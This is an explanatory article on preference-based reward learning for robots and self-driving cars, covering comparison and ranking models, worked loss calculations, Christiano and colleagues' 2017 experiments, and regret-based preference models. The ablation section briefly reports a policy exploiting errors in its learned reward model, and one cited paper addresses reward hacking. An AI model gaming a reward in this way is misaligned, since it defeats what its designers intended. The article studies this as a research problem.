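# Learning from human preference rankings of trajectories in robotics and driving: methods, costs and limits

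## What it means to learn from rankings of trajectories

Learning from preference rankings teaches a robot or a self-driving car which behaviour people want from it. People watch two or more recordings of the machine and say which they prefer. A program then looks for a way of scoring behaviour that agrees with their choices, and engineers use the scores to improve the machine or to grade it. The older literature calls this preference-based reinforcement learning. Most people now know it as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the name under which it spread to chatbots. It suits physical machines because people can often tell a good movement from a bad one even when they cannot perform the good one or write down what makes it good.

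### The vocabulary, with a car and a cyclist

Take a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while other traffic approaches from the front. The *state* is everything about the scene at one instant that bears on what happens next: where the car, the cyclist and the oncoming vehicles are, how fast each moves, where the lane ends. An *action* is what the car does at that instant, here a steering angle and some pressure on the accelerator or brake. The *policy* is the rule, these days usually a neural network, that turns each state into an action. (A real car has no direct access to the state, only to camera images and other sensor readings, which the literature calls observations. Much of the mathematics works the same way on those.)

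A *rollout* is one run of the policy. It produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. If the car acts ten times a second, a ten-second rollout produces a hundred states and a hundred actions. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the two seconds when the car is level with the cyclist. The *annotator*, the person who judges the segment, normally sees it as a video clip.

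A *reward function* r gives every state and action a number for how good it is, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

R = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

The same sum over a segment is the *partial return*. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy whose trajectories have the highest average return. Many authors also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that the same reward counts for more now than later. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, omits that factor and points out that a score for a whole trajectory need not be a sum over instants. Such a score can penalize a car that pulls out, drops back and pulls out again, even though it is hard to identify the instant at which the car did something wrong.

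### Why not write the reward by hand, or show the car what to do

Suppose an engineer deducts 1 point for every second the car spends stuck behind the cyclist, and p points for every second it spends closer than 1.5 metres to the cyclist. In pass A, the car squeezes by at once and is too close for two seconds, so the return is −2p. In pass B, it waits eight seconds for a gap and then leaves plenty of room, so the return is −8. With p = 3 the car squeezes by, since −6 is higher than −8. With p = 5 it waits. But on a busier road where the wait is twelve seconds, the car with p = 5 squeezes by, because −10 is higher than −12. The engineer didn't decide that it should, having picked p with the quieter road in mind. The formula also has no term for the speed of the pass, a wet surface or a cyclist who wobbles.

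Rewards for household tasks are also hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of what the robot's sensors measure, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. The problem is harder in swarm robotics, where many small robots have to achieve something together, because the engineer knows what the swarm should do but not what to reward in each robot. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) compares this to designing an ant so that the colony does its job.

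The obvious alternative to ranking trajectories is to demonstrate them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a person's demonstrations and searches for a reward function under which they are optimal or nearly so. This requires a person who can demonstrate the task well. Steering a robot arm with many joints by remote control is hard, steering a robot whose body is nothing like a human's is harder still, and nobody can act as one member of a swarm. An ordinary driver cannot demonstrate an emergency swerve at the limit of the tyres' grip, but she may well be able to watch two swerves on video and say which she would rather have been a passenger for.

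People can also demonstrate a task competently and still not want a robot to do it their way. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If that is right, a car that copied its owner's way of overtaking would pass cyclists closer than the owner likes as a passenger. More or better demonstrations from the same driver would not help, because they still would not show how the owner wants to be driven.

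Judging a trajectory requires less of a person than demonstrating one. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) argue in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that an expert who cannot produce a behaviour may still recognise it, and may also be able to say which of two imperfect attempts is closer to it. The robot generates the attempts itself, so its body can at least perform them, which is not always true of movements a human teacher makes with a human arm.

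### What the person does and what the learner receives

Comparisons are one of several forms of feedback that are easily confused. The table lists these forms for the cyclist example.

| Form | What the person does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Watches two passes and says which is better, or that they are equal | An ordered pair or a tie, with no hint of how large the difference is |
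| Ranking | Puts several passes in order from best to worst | An ordering, which implies a comparison for every pair |
| Rating | Gives one pass a score on a fixed scale | A number or label for that one trajectory |
| Demonstration | Drives past the cyclist herself | An action for every state along the way |
| Correction | Takes the wheel partway through | The moment at which she stepped in, and what she did instead |

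In hybrid forms of feedback, a person may pick the best of K trajectories without ordering the rest, which yields K − 1 comparisons, or move a slider to show how much better one option is. Bıyık develops learning methods for both.

The rows differ mostly in how they trade effort against information. A demonstration of the ten-second pass contains a hundred choices of action, while a comparison contains very little information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, note that a choice between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down gives at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Comparisons are easier for the annotator, but Bıyık (2025), in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, concedes that comparisons and ratings may need so many more rounds of interaction than demonstrations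 that they become impractical for the ordinary users they were supposed to help. One solution is to start with a few rough demonstrations and settle the details by comparison.

Ratings can give more information than comparisons, since scores of 4 and 2 show both an order and a distance, but the annotator has to keep the scale steady, so that a 4 on Friday means what it meant on Monday. Bıyık and colleagues hold that ratings are more mentally demanding than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues report only that people found comparisons easier in some domains and that the answers were equally useful for learning. Unlike a rating, a comparison doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. If the car nearly hits the cyclist in both trajectories, one is still ranked above the other. Bıyık's thesis includes a method that collects labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" alongside the comparisons,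 with experiments on the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton, whose wearer physically feels a bad gait.

Corrections are attractive because people make them anyway, for example by grabbing a robot's arm when it is about to spill something. But this can be dangerous, and it is not obvious how to interpret a correction. According to the 2025 overview by Bıyık, earlier methods often treated every intervention as the same fixed penalty, which ignores how the person changed the movement and what she was trying to achieve.

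### How much a ranking contains

A ranking of K trajectories implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each trajectory can be paired with K − 1 others and K(K − 1) counts every pair twice. Four trajectories give 6 comparisons and ten give 45. An annotator who ranks ten clips has not necessarily done as much work as one who answers 45 separate comparisons.

She has not, and the engineer's formula shows why. Let pass C be the twelve-second wait, with a return of −12, and suppose the annotator ranks B first, C second and A, the squeeze, last. Three comparisons follow:

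- B beats C. This is true whatever p is, since −8 always beats −12, so the learner finds out nothing about p.
- B beats A. This requires p to be greater than 4.
- C beats A. This requires p to be greater than 6, which already covers the previous line.

The pairwise comparisons in a ranking are partly redundant. If the order of K trajectories is consistent, the K − 1 comparisons between neighbours determine all the others. Ten trajectories, for example, form 45 pairs, and 45 separate yes-or-no answers could carry up to 45 bits. But ten trajectories have only about 3.6 million possible orderings, so a full ranking carries at most about 22 bits.

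If an annotator ranking ten clips misses a near-collision in one and ranks it first instead of last, all nine comparisons involving that clip are wrong, whereas separate questions would have given her nine chances to notice. A learner that treats the ranking's 45 comparisons as independent evidence will be overconfident. A standard remedy is to model a ranking of K clips as K − 1 successive choices, in which the annotator picks the best clip, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

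### From swarm robots to pretrained models

The idea took its present form around 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the robot runs a candidate policy and an expert ranks it against the earlier ones. A program fits a scoring function to the whole ranking, which contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs after t policies, then searches for a next candidate that scores well and differs from the old policies. The experimental tasks were getting one robot through a maze and synchronising the movements of two robots. In the same year, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues applied preferences to individual actions, ranking those available in a given state by running the policy onward from each. Wilson and colleagues point out that this method needed to know the reward already and did not ask a person for preferences.

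*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) then reduced the expert's work to one question per round, whether the new trajectory was better than the best so far, and chose each new trajectory by considering how useful the answer would be. It was tested on two simulated problems, driving a weak car up a hill and scheduling drug doses for cancer. In about 15 rounds it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory and needed about seven rounds for the car and two for the drug schedule. Wilson and colleagues (2012) objected to judging long trajectories and instead showed pairs of short ones from the same starting state, lasting a few seconds for a simulated bicycle. Both papers give good evidence that a learner can learn a lot from a few dozen binary answers, but a program gave those answers in place of a person, so the results don't show whether people would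 answer reliably.

Two lines of work from 2017 set the pattern for most of what followed. Sadigh and colleagues, working on simulated driving, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known trajectory features and had the program choose the pairs of trajectories whose comparison would rule out the most candidate weights. This method needs few questions but depends on someone choosing the right features. Christiano and colleagues took the basic approach from Akrour's group and the short clips from Wilson's, dropped the requirement that clips share a starting state, and trained neural networks on the preferences of non-expert contractors. Developers of language models then applied the method to text, with written answers in place of trajectories, and it became much better known there than in robotics.

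Learning from human preferences has since returned to robotics through large pretrained models. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Octo, for example, was trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, and Bıyık reports that adapting such models to a new task usually takes hundreds more, which a person must produce by remote control. He proposes comparisons, ratings and spoken feedback as a less laborious way to adapt them and expects interest in these methods to grow, though his evidence comes largely from his own group's work. Pretrained models have also begun to replace human judges. In RL-VLM-F, a *vision-language model*, which can answer questions about pictures, makes the comparisons instead of a person. ReWiND, from Bıyık's group, uses no comparisons and trains a network to estimate task progress from video, with successful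 recordings played partly in reverse as examples of failure. Bıyık cautions that off-the-shelf pretrained models learned mostly from footage of people but are now used to judge robots. In driving, human judgement is used for evaluation as well as training. The Rater Feedback Score, from the robotaxi company Waymo, measures how closely a planned trajectory matches trajectories that people rated highly.

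## Turning comparisons into a reward function

An annotator who prefers one pass of the cyclist to another hasn't given either pass a score, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every state and action. Nearly all the methods in this literature get from one to the other with the same assumption: the annotator has some reward function in her head, she tends to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, and she makes more mistakes when the two returns are close. A program then searches for the reward function under which her answers are most probable. (Whether people judge a clip by anything like a sum is doubtful, but the mathematics here takes it for granted.)

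### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The usual model of the mistakes comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If a reward model gives two segments the partial returns R₁ and R₂, the probability that the annotator prefers segment 1 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

The exponential turns each return, which may be negative, into a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The form on the right shows that the probabilities depend only on the difference between the returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

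To fit the reward model, the program minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons collected so far, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the annotator's answer to each one. They are 1 and 0 if she preferred segment 1, 0 and 1 if she preferred segment 2, and ½ each if she called it a tie. Unless there is a tie, one of the two terms is zero, and the loss for that comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to her answer.

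If two segments have returns of 2 and 1, the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 that the rater prefers the first. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. If the rater calls it a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81. Training can reduce the loss on a tie only by moving the returns closer together, and the minimum is 0.69, when they are equal.

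When the person prefers the trajectory with the lower return, the loss grows almost linearly with the difference in returns. With returns of 10 and 0 it is about 10, so one accidental answer on an obvious pair adds as much to the total loss as 32 answers with a loss of 0.31 each. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice is. The probability of 0.73 in the earlier example barely changes, becoming 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71, but no answer can now have a probability below 0.05 or a loss above 3.0.

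### Rankings of three or more

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends this to rankings, again treated as successive choices of the best remaining trajectory. For three trajectories,

P(1, then 2, then 3) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + exp(R₃)) × exp(R₂) / (exp(R₂) + exp(R₃))

With returns of 2, 1 and 0, the order from best to worst has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the exact reverse has a probability of 0.02. Treating the ranking as three separate comparisons would give the best-to-worst order a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.47. The figures are close, but the separate comparisons also assign 13% of the probability to circular answers (such as A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which no ranking can contain. With only two trajectories, the ranking formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, as *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023)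 states.

*HALO* (2025), which learns a reward for robot navigation, applies the Plackett–Luce model to rankings of the actions open to the robot at each moment, because comparing 25 candidate actions in pairs would take 300 comparisons. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, give a stronger reason to use rankings. They consider anonymous answers from annotators with different tastes, such as timid and aggressive drivers. Pairwise comparisons may not be enough to separate these groups, no matter how many comparisons are collected. Under the Plackett–Luce model and with unlimited data, rankings of K trajectories are enough for up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! groups, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! means factorial. Rankings of six trajectories are therefore enough for two groups, and rankings of eight trajectories are enough for six groups.

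### One step of learning

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features. For the two passes from before, A squeezing by and B waiting for a gap, the features are distance from the cyclist, average speed and distance from the centre of the lane. The starting weights in the table are guesses that reward speed and distance from the cyclist, and penalise distance from the lane's centre.

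| Feature | Pass A | Pass B | B minus A | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the cyclist (m) | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Speed (tens of m/s) | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Lane offset (m) | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | −1.00 | −0.69 |

Under the old weights B scores 0.5 less than A, so the model gives a probability of only 0.38 that the annotator prefers B. She prefers B. *Gradient descent* then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

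new weights = old weights + η × (1 − P) × (features of B − features of A)

Here η is the step size, say 0.5, and P is the model's probability for the observed answer, 0.38. The factor 1 − P makes the step large when that probability is low and nearly zero when it is close to 1. Each weight changes by 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 times the difference in its feature between the two trajectories. After the update, B scores 0.2 more than A, its probability of being preferred rises to 0.55, and the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.60.

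The penalty for lane offset shrank, although the annotator may dislike drifting across the road. The car has to move out by a metre to leave the cyclist an extra metre of room, so gap and offset rose together, and one comparison can't show which she liked. A hundred comparisons can't show it either if the cyclist always rides in the same place. The learner needs a pair that separates the two features, such as two clips of an empty road with different offsets.

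In a neural network, the same factor 1 − P also applies at every time step. Training pushes the predicted reward up equally at each step of the preferred clip and down equally at each step of the rejected clip, because every step contributes equally to the sum. If half a second of a two-second clip determined the preference, the network can only learn which half-second from other comparisons.

### What the answers leave undetermined

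Adding a constant c to the reward for every second raises the total reward of each two-second clip by 2c. The difference between two such clips stays the same, and so do the predicted answers, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine c. Comparisons between clips of different lengths can, because an eight-second wait gains 8c and a twelve-second wait gains 12c.

Adding a constant to the reward does no harm if every run of the robot lasts equally long. But if a run ends when the robot falls over, a positive constant encourages the robot to stay up and a negative one encourages it to fall early. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their simulations for a related reason. The end of a run would have given the learner information about the task without any human answer. They replaced these endings with a penalty for falling, which the learner had to discover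 through comparisons.

The scale of the reward is also uncertain, since it depends on how noisy the annotator is. Researchers often multiply the difference in reward by a *rationality coefficient* β, so that P = 1 / (1 + exp(β(R₂ − R₁))). Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities, so the answers determine only the product of the two. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that if an annotator gets a pair right 90% of the time, halving β lowers that to 75%, as would halving the difference in quality between the two trajectories.

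One way to measure β is to tell the annotator which reward function to use and see how often her choices depart from it, which *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does in a separate calibration phase. That paper says it favours simplicity over practicality, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the approach as infeasible for most tasks. Someone who applies a given rule with 90% accuracy also may not apply her own preferences with the same accuracy. Most systems instead fix β at 1.

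Choosing an arbitrary scale for the learned reward does little harm if the robot optimises only that reward, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The scale matters once engineers add other terms, such as a penalty for energy use or a bonus for exploration, because it affects how much those terms count relative to the learned reward.

Noise in the answers can be useful, though, because it shows how strongly an annotator prefers one outcome to another. Suppose waiting behind the cyclist is worth 1, a near miss 0 and a clean early pass x, and that pulling out early ends in a near miss half the time. The car should wait if x = 1.5, since pulling out is then worth 0.75 on average, but it should go if x = 3, which raises the average to 1.5. An annotator who never made mistakes would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so her rankings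 couldn't distinguish the two values of x. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 would prefer the clean pass to the wait 62% of the time if x = 1.5 and 88% of the time if x = 3, so enough repeated answers would reveal x.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. If β is known, unlimited comparisons between clips of every length, including comparisons of a single step with an empty clip, determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the training environment. They don't determine the reward of transitions that can't occur there, which could matter if a car trains in a simulator without ice and then drives on ice.

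If the annotator compares only whole trajectories from the usual starting states, the comparisons also leave the reward free to change by *potential shaping*. The engineer picks any function of the state, adds reward when it rises and subtracts reward when it falls. Over a whole trajectory, these changes cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. If the function has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift equally and the best policy stays the same.

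Skalse and colleagues stress that the result about scale depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. They also leave to future work the case of clips with a minimum or maximum length, which is what annotators actually see. In practice, researchers set the reward's scale by convention. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, keep the length of the weight vector at 1 or below. Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

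### Linear, Gaussian-process and neural reward models

A linear reward has one weight per feature, so a few dozen answers can be enough to estimate it. Bıyık and Sadigh used four features in a driving simulator: distance from the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. Ten people answered 150 queries. About 70 were enough for safe and sensible steering, though only in one scenario and with the speed fixed. The learned weights were similar across most participants, consistent with the earlier experiment by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*. But the model also learned the preferences of one participant who preferred collisions to leaving the road, and of another who mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to go faster.

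A linear reward can favor higher or lower speeds, but it can't favor a moderate speed unless someone adds a feature for that. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed around this weakness. A Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base, hit golf balls at eight targets, and each participant privately assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot controlled the speed and angle of the shot. A linear function of speed and angle always has its maximum at an extreme, so a robot with a linear reward could never learn to aim for a target in the middle.

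A *Gaussian process* can represent a reward that peaks in the middle of a feature's range. It is a probability distribution over functions, based on the assumption that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and each answer narrows the distribution around the trajectories compared. Bıyık and colleagues also replaced the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model with the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar shape, and removed the undetermined constant by fixing the reward at zero for one arbitrary point. After 15 queries per method, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the participants' answers to new queries, and the linear model predicted 62%. The participants rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the linear model.

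The exact figures are weak evidence because the test set contained only five answers from each of ten people, and the task was designed so that a linear reward would do poorly. When queries were chosen at random, the Gaussian process predicted no better than the linear model. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, as expected, but the Gaussian process caught up.

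Gaussian processes become harder to fit as the number of features grows, and someone still has to choose the features. A neural network can start from joint positions or camera images and represent almost any function of them, including ones nobody has defined, such as how much a motion looks like a backflip. It needs more comparisons because it has thousands of weights to fit and no built-in assumptions about which features matter. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, where the input was the screen. They note that the robots' true rewards were quadratic functions of the inputs, so a simpler model would have been enough, but they chose a network so that the same method would also work for tasks whose reward has no known formula.

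### The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues

For the simulated robots, the learning loop works as follows.

1. The policy starts out as a neural network with random weights and produces rollouts in a physics simulator. A quarter of all the comparisons use clips from this untrained policy.
2. The program cuts the rollouts into clips of 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. It forms ten times as many pairs as it will show, has three reward models predict the answer to each, and sends the annotator the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
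3. The annotator chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards the "can't tell" answers. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker.
4. Each of the three reward models, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement so that some appear twice and others not at all. The program also holds back about 37% of the data from each model to check for overfitting.
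5. The program normalises the output of each reward model separately and averages the three. Without the normalisation, a model that happened to settle on a large scale would dominate the average.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), adjusts the policy towards higher predicted reward. It limits how far each update can change the policy. A small bonus for varied actions keeps the robot exploring as the predicted reward changes.

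The three models form an *ensemble*. They tend to agree where many comparisons constrain them and may differ where few do, so their disagreement is an easily computed estimate of the learner's uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues call this estimate a crude approximation, and later work on query selection tries to improve on it.

Policy training, labelling and reward fitting all run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising on the current reward model while the annotator watches clips from a few minutes ago. This saves time, but the reward changes as the policy learns. The researchers therefore chose *policy gradient* methods such as TRPO, which adjust the policy directly and cope comparatively well with a changing reward. The annotator also gets fewer questions as training goes on, and the rate halves after the first two million simulated time steps. Training needs a good reward model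 early, but some questions have to be kept for the new situations that a better policy gets into.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues ran their main test on eight simulated robot tasks with known reward functions, which the learner couldn't see. They trained some policies on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

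With 700 labels, the learned rewards nearly matched the true reward on all the tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than the true reward. The researchers suspect that the learned reward guided the robot earlier by giving it credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. But on the four-legged Ant, people did clearly better than the scripted teacher, apparently because they had been told to prefer an upright robot.

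The evidence from human labellers is more limited than the evidence from the scripted teacher. The scripted results are averages of five runs, while each human result is a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight tasks. The contractors' instructions also more or less stated the true reward in words. The experiment shows that people can communicate a known goal through comparisons with little loss, which isn't quite the same as showing that comparisons can reveal what people want.

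The researchers taught the simulated Hopper robot to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, using about 900 of their own comparisons and no hand-written reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated practice, equivalent to three days of continuous jumping by a single physical robot. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height. This reward also produced a flip, but they judged it much less elegant, and no outsider rated the two. With 800 comparisons they taught a simulated two-legged runner, the Half-Cheetah, to move on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught a policy to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro, although changes of background confused it.

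Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, using 700 scripted answers and five runs for each robot task.

- Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly, because the policy later reached situations that the reward model had never seen and exploited its errors there.
- Comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame.
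- Choosing queries by disagreement between the reward models, instead of at random, made some tasks worse.
- Training the reward model to predict exact scores for clips worked much worse on the robot tasks than training it to predict comparisons.

The researchers attribute the finding about scores to the scale of the rewards, which varied so much that the scores were hard to fit, while comparisons smoothed out the variation. Human inconsistency played no part, because the scripted teacher supplied perfectly accurate scores.

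### What later methods kept

All of this work dates from 2017 and used small networks, simple simulated bodies and no pretrained models. The reward-fitting method is still in use. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model over summed rewards and the same loss, with ties labelled ½. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits an ensemble of ten networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, the same size as in 2017, and also picks the queries on which their predictions vary most.

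Policy training has changed more, because 70 hours of repeated falls is acceptable only in a simulator. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) builds on the 2017 method but describes PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, as too inefficient with experience for real robots. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, keep the loss and add a second network that predicts how the robot's state will change after each action. The program uses these predictions to plan and to generate clips for the annotator, who can reject bad behavior before the robot performs it. They report needing far fewer interactions with the environment, although the second network first needs a lot of its own data. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still alternates between training the reward model and the policy,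 but fits a Plackett–Luce model to rankings from a vision-language model. It collects only one new trajectory per round, since a physical robot can't easily return to exactly the same starting state for several attempts.

*Robometer* (2026), a reward model for many different robots and tasks, uses a network that takes in both videos at once and predicts the preference directly, so it can compare them moment by moment. Under the Bradley–Terry approach, the network scores each video separately and only the loss compares the two scores. In a test by Robometer's developers on unfamiliar data, processing the videos together raised the rank correlation between the predicted and correct order of trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655. However, a preference between two videos doesn't provide the reward a robot needs for a single video, so Robometer also trains the network to estimate task progress and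 success.

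## What a person's preference between two trajectories expresses

The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores of two clips into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, but it does not specify what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues used a clip's partial return, the reward collected during the clip, and most later work has done the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. A learner that assumes the wrong measure can fit people's answers and still infer the wrong reward.

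### Two scores for the same clip

Nothing before or after a clip affects its partial return. Regret needs one more quantity, the *value* of a state, V*(s), which is the highest average return that the machine could still collect from that state onward. In a world without chance, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

V*(first state) is the highest total reward the machine could have achieved from the start of the clip. The bracket is the reward it collected during the clip plus the highest total it could still achieve from the end of the clip. A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0, and each mistake increases the regret. The annotator prefers clip 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

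Knox and colleagues give two cases in which the scores disagree. In the first, a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. In the second, a car is moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip the car brakes too late, but the clip ends before the impact. In the other it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The numbers in the table are based on the assumptions that the goal is five steps away and that the car loses 100 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape.

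| Clip | Value at the start | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Robot takes two steps away from it | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Car brakes too late, clip ends before the impact | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The two robot clips have the same partial return, so a model based on partial return predicts no preference between them. For the driving clips, it predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash, with a probability of 0.99. A model based on regret predicts that people will prefer the robot that approaches the goal and the car that escapes. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will share these preferences. That seems right, although they chose the examples to make their point.

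Chance complicates the definition. Suppose a car overtakes on a blind bend and, luckily, nothing is coming. The formula above gives the manoeuvre a good score because it ended well. The general definition of regret uses the expected result of each action instead:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

Q*(s, a) is the highest average return available after taking action a in state s, and the *advantage* A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so overtaking on the blind bend now has a high regret however it turns out. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) keeps the simpler formula, with its sign reversed, as a third account called the *change in expected return*. It describes annotators who care where a clip leads but also give credit for luck.

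All three accounts agree if two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from showing people short clips from the middle of a run.

### The argument for regret

The argument that learners should assume regret has four premises:

1. Annotators consider where a clip starts and where it leaves the machine, as well as what happens in between.
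2. They judge those states by the best behaviour available from them.
3. They judge decisions and give no credit for luck.
4. A learner that assumes the right score learns a better reward function from the same answers.

Knox and colleagues tested much of this with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. The van also loses 1 point for each move on plain road and 2 on brick, gains 1 for a coin and loses 1 for a roadblock. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these rewards as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

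People considered more than the reward in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, their answers correlated with how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 or more. Regret also predicted the answers better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model assigned the observed answer a geometric average probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for partial return. Neither model predicted individual choices well, although part of the loss comes from ties, for which the loss can't be lower than 0.69.

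With small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had already collected a second batch of pairs to help the partial return model, whose policies did worse than random driving without it.

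Nothing in the game is random, so it can't be used to test whether people give credit for luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, and asked each group of ten people a different question. They meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw out judgements about outcomes, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Because the groups were so small, the premise about luck remains mostly untested.

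Judging by regret also requires the annotator to know a lot about the task. To see that a car has braked too late, she has to know roughly how far it needs to stop on that surface. Someone watching a robot hand may mark down an odd grip that is the start of the quickest solution. Knox and colleagues accept that the regret assumption is less true when annotators have less expertise, and compare it to the assumption in learning from demonstrations that the demonstrator is good at the task. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted the answers better. That result is a reasonable answer to the concern for a game whose rules people had just learned, but it is weaker support for using regret with a robot whose mechanics the annotator doesn't understand.

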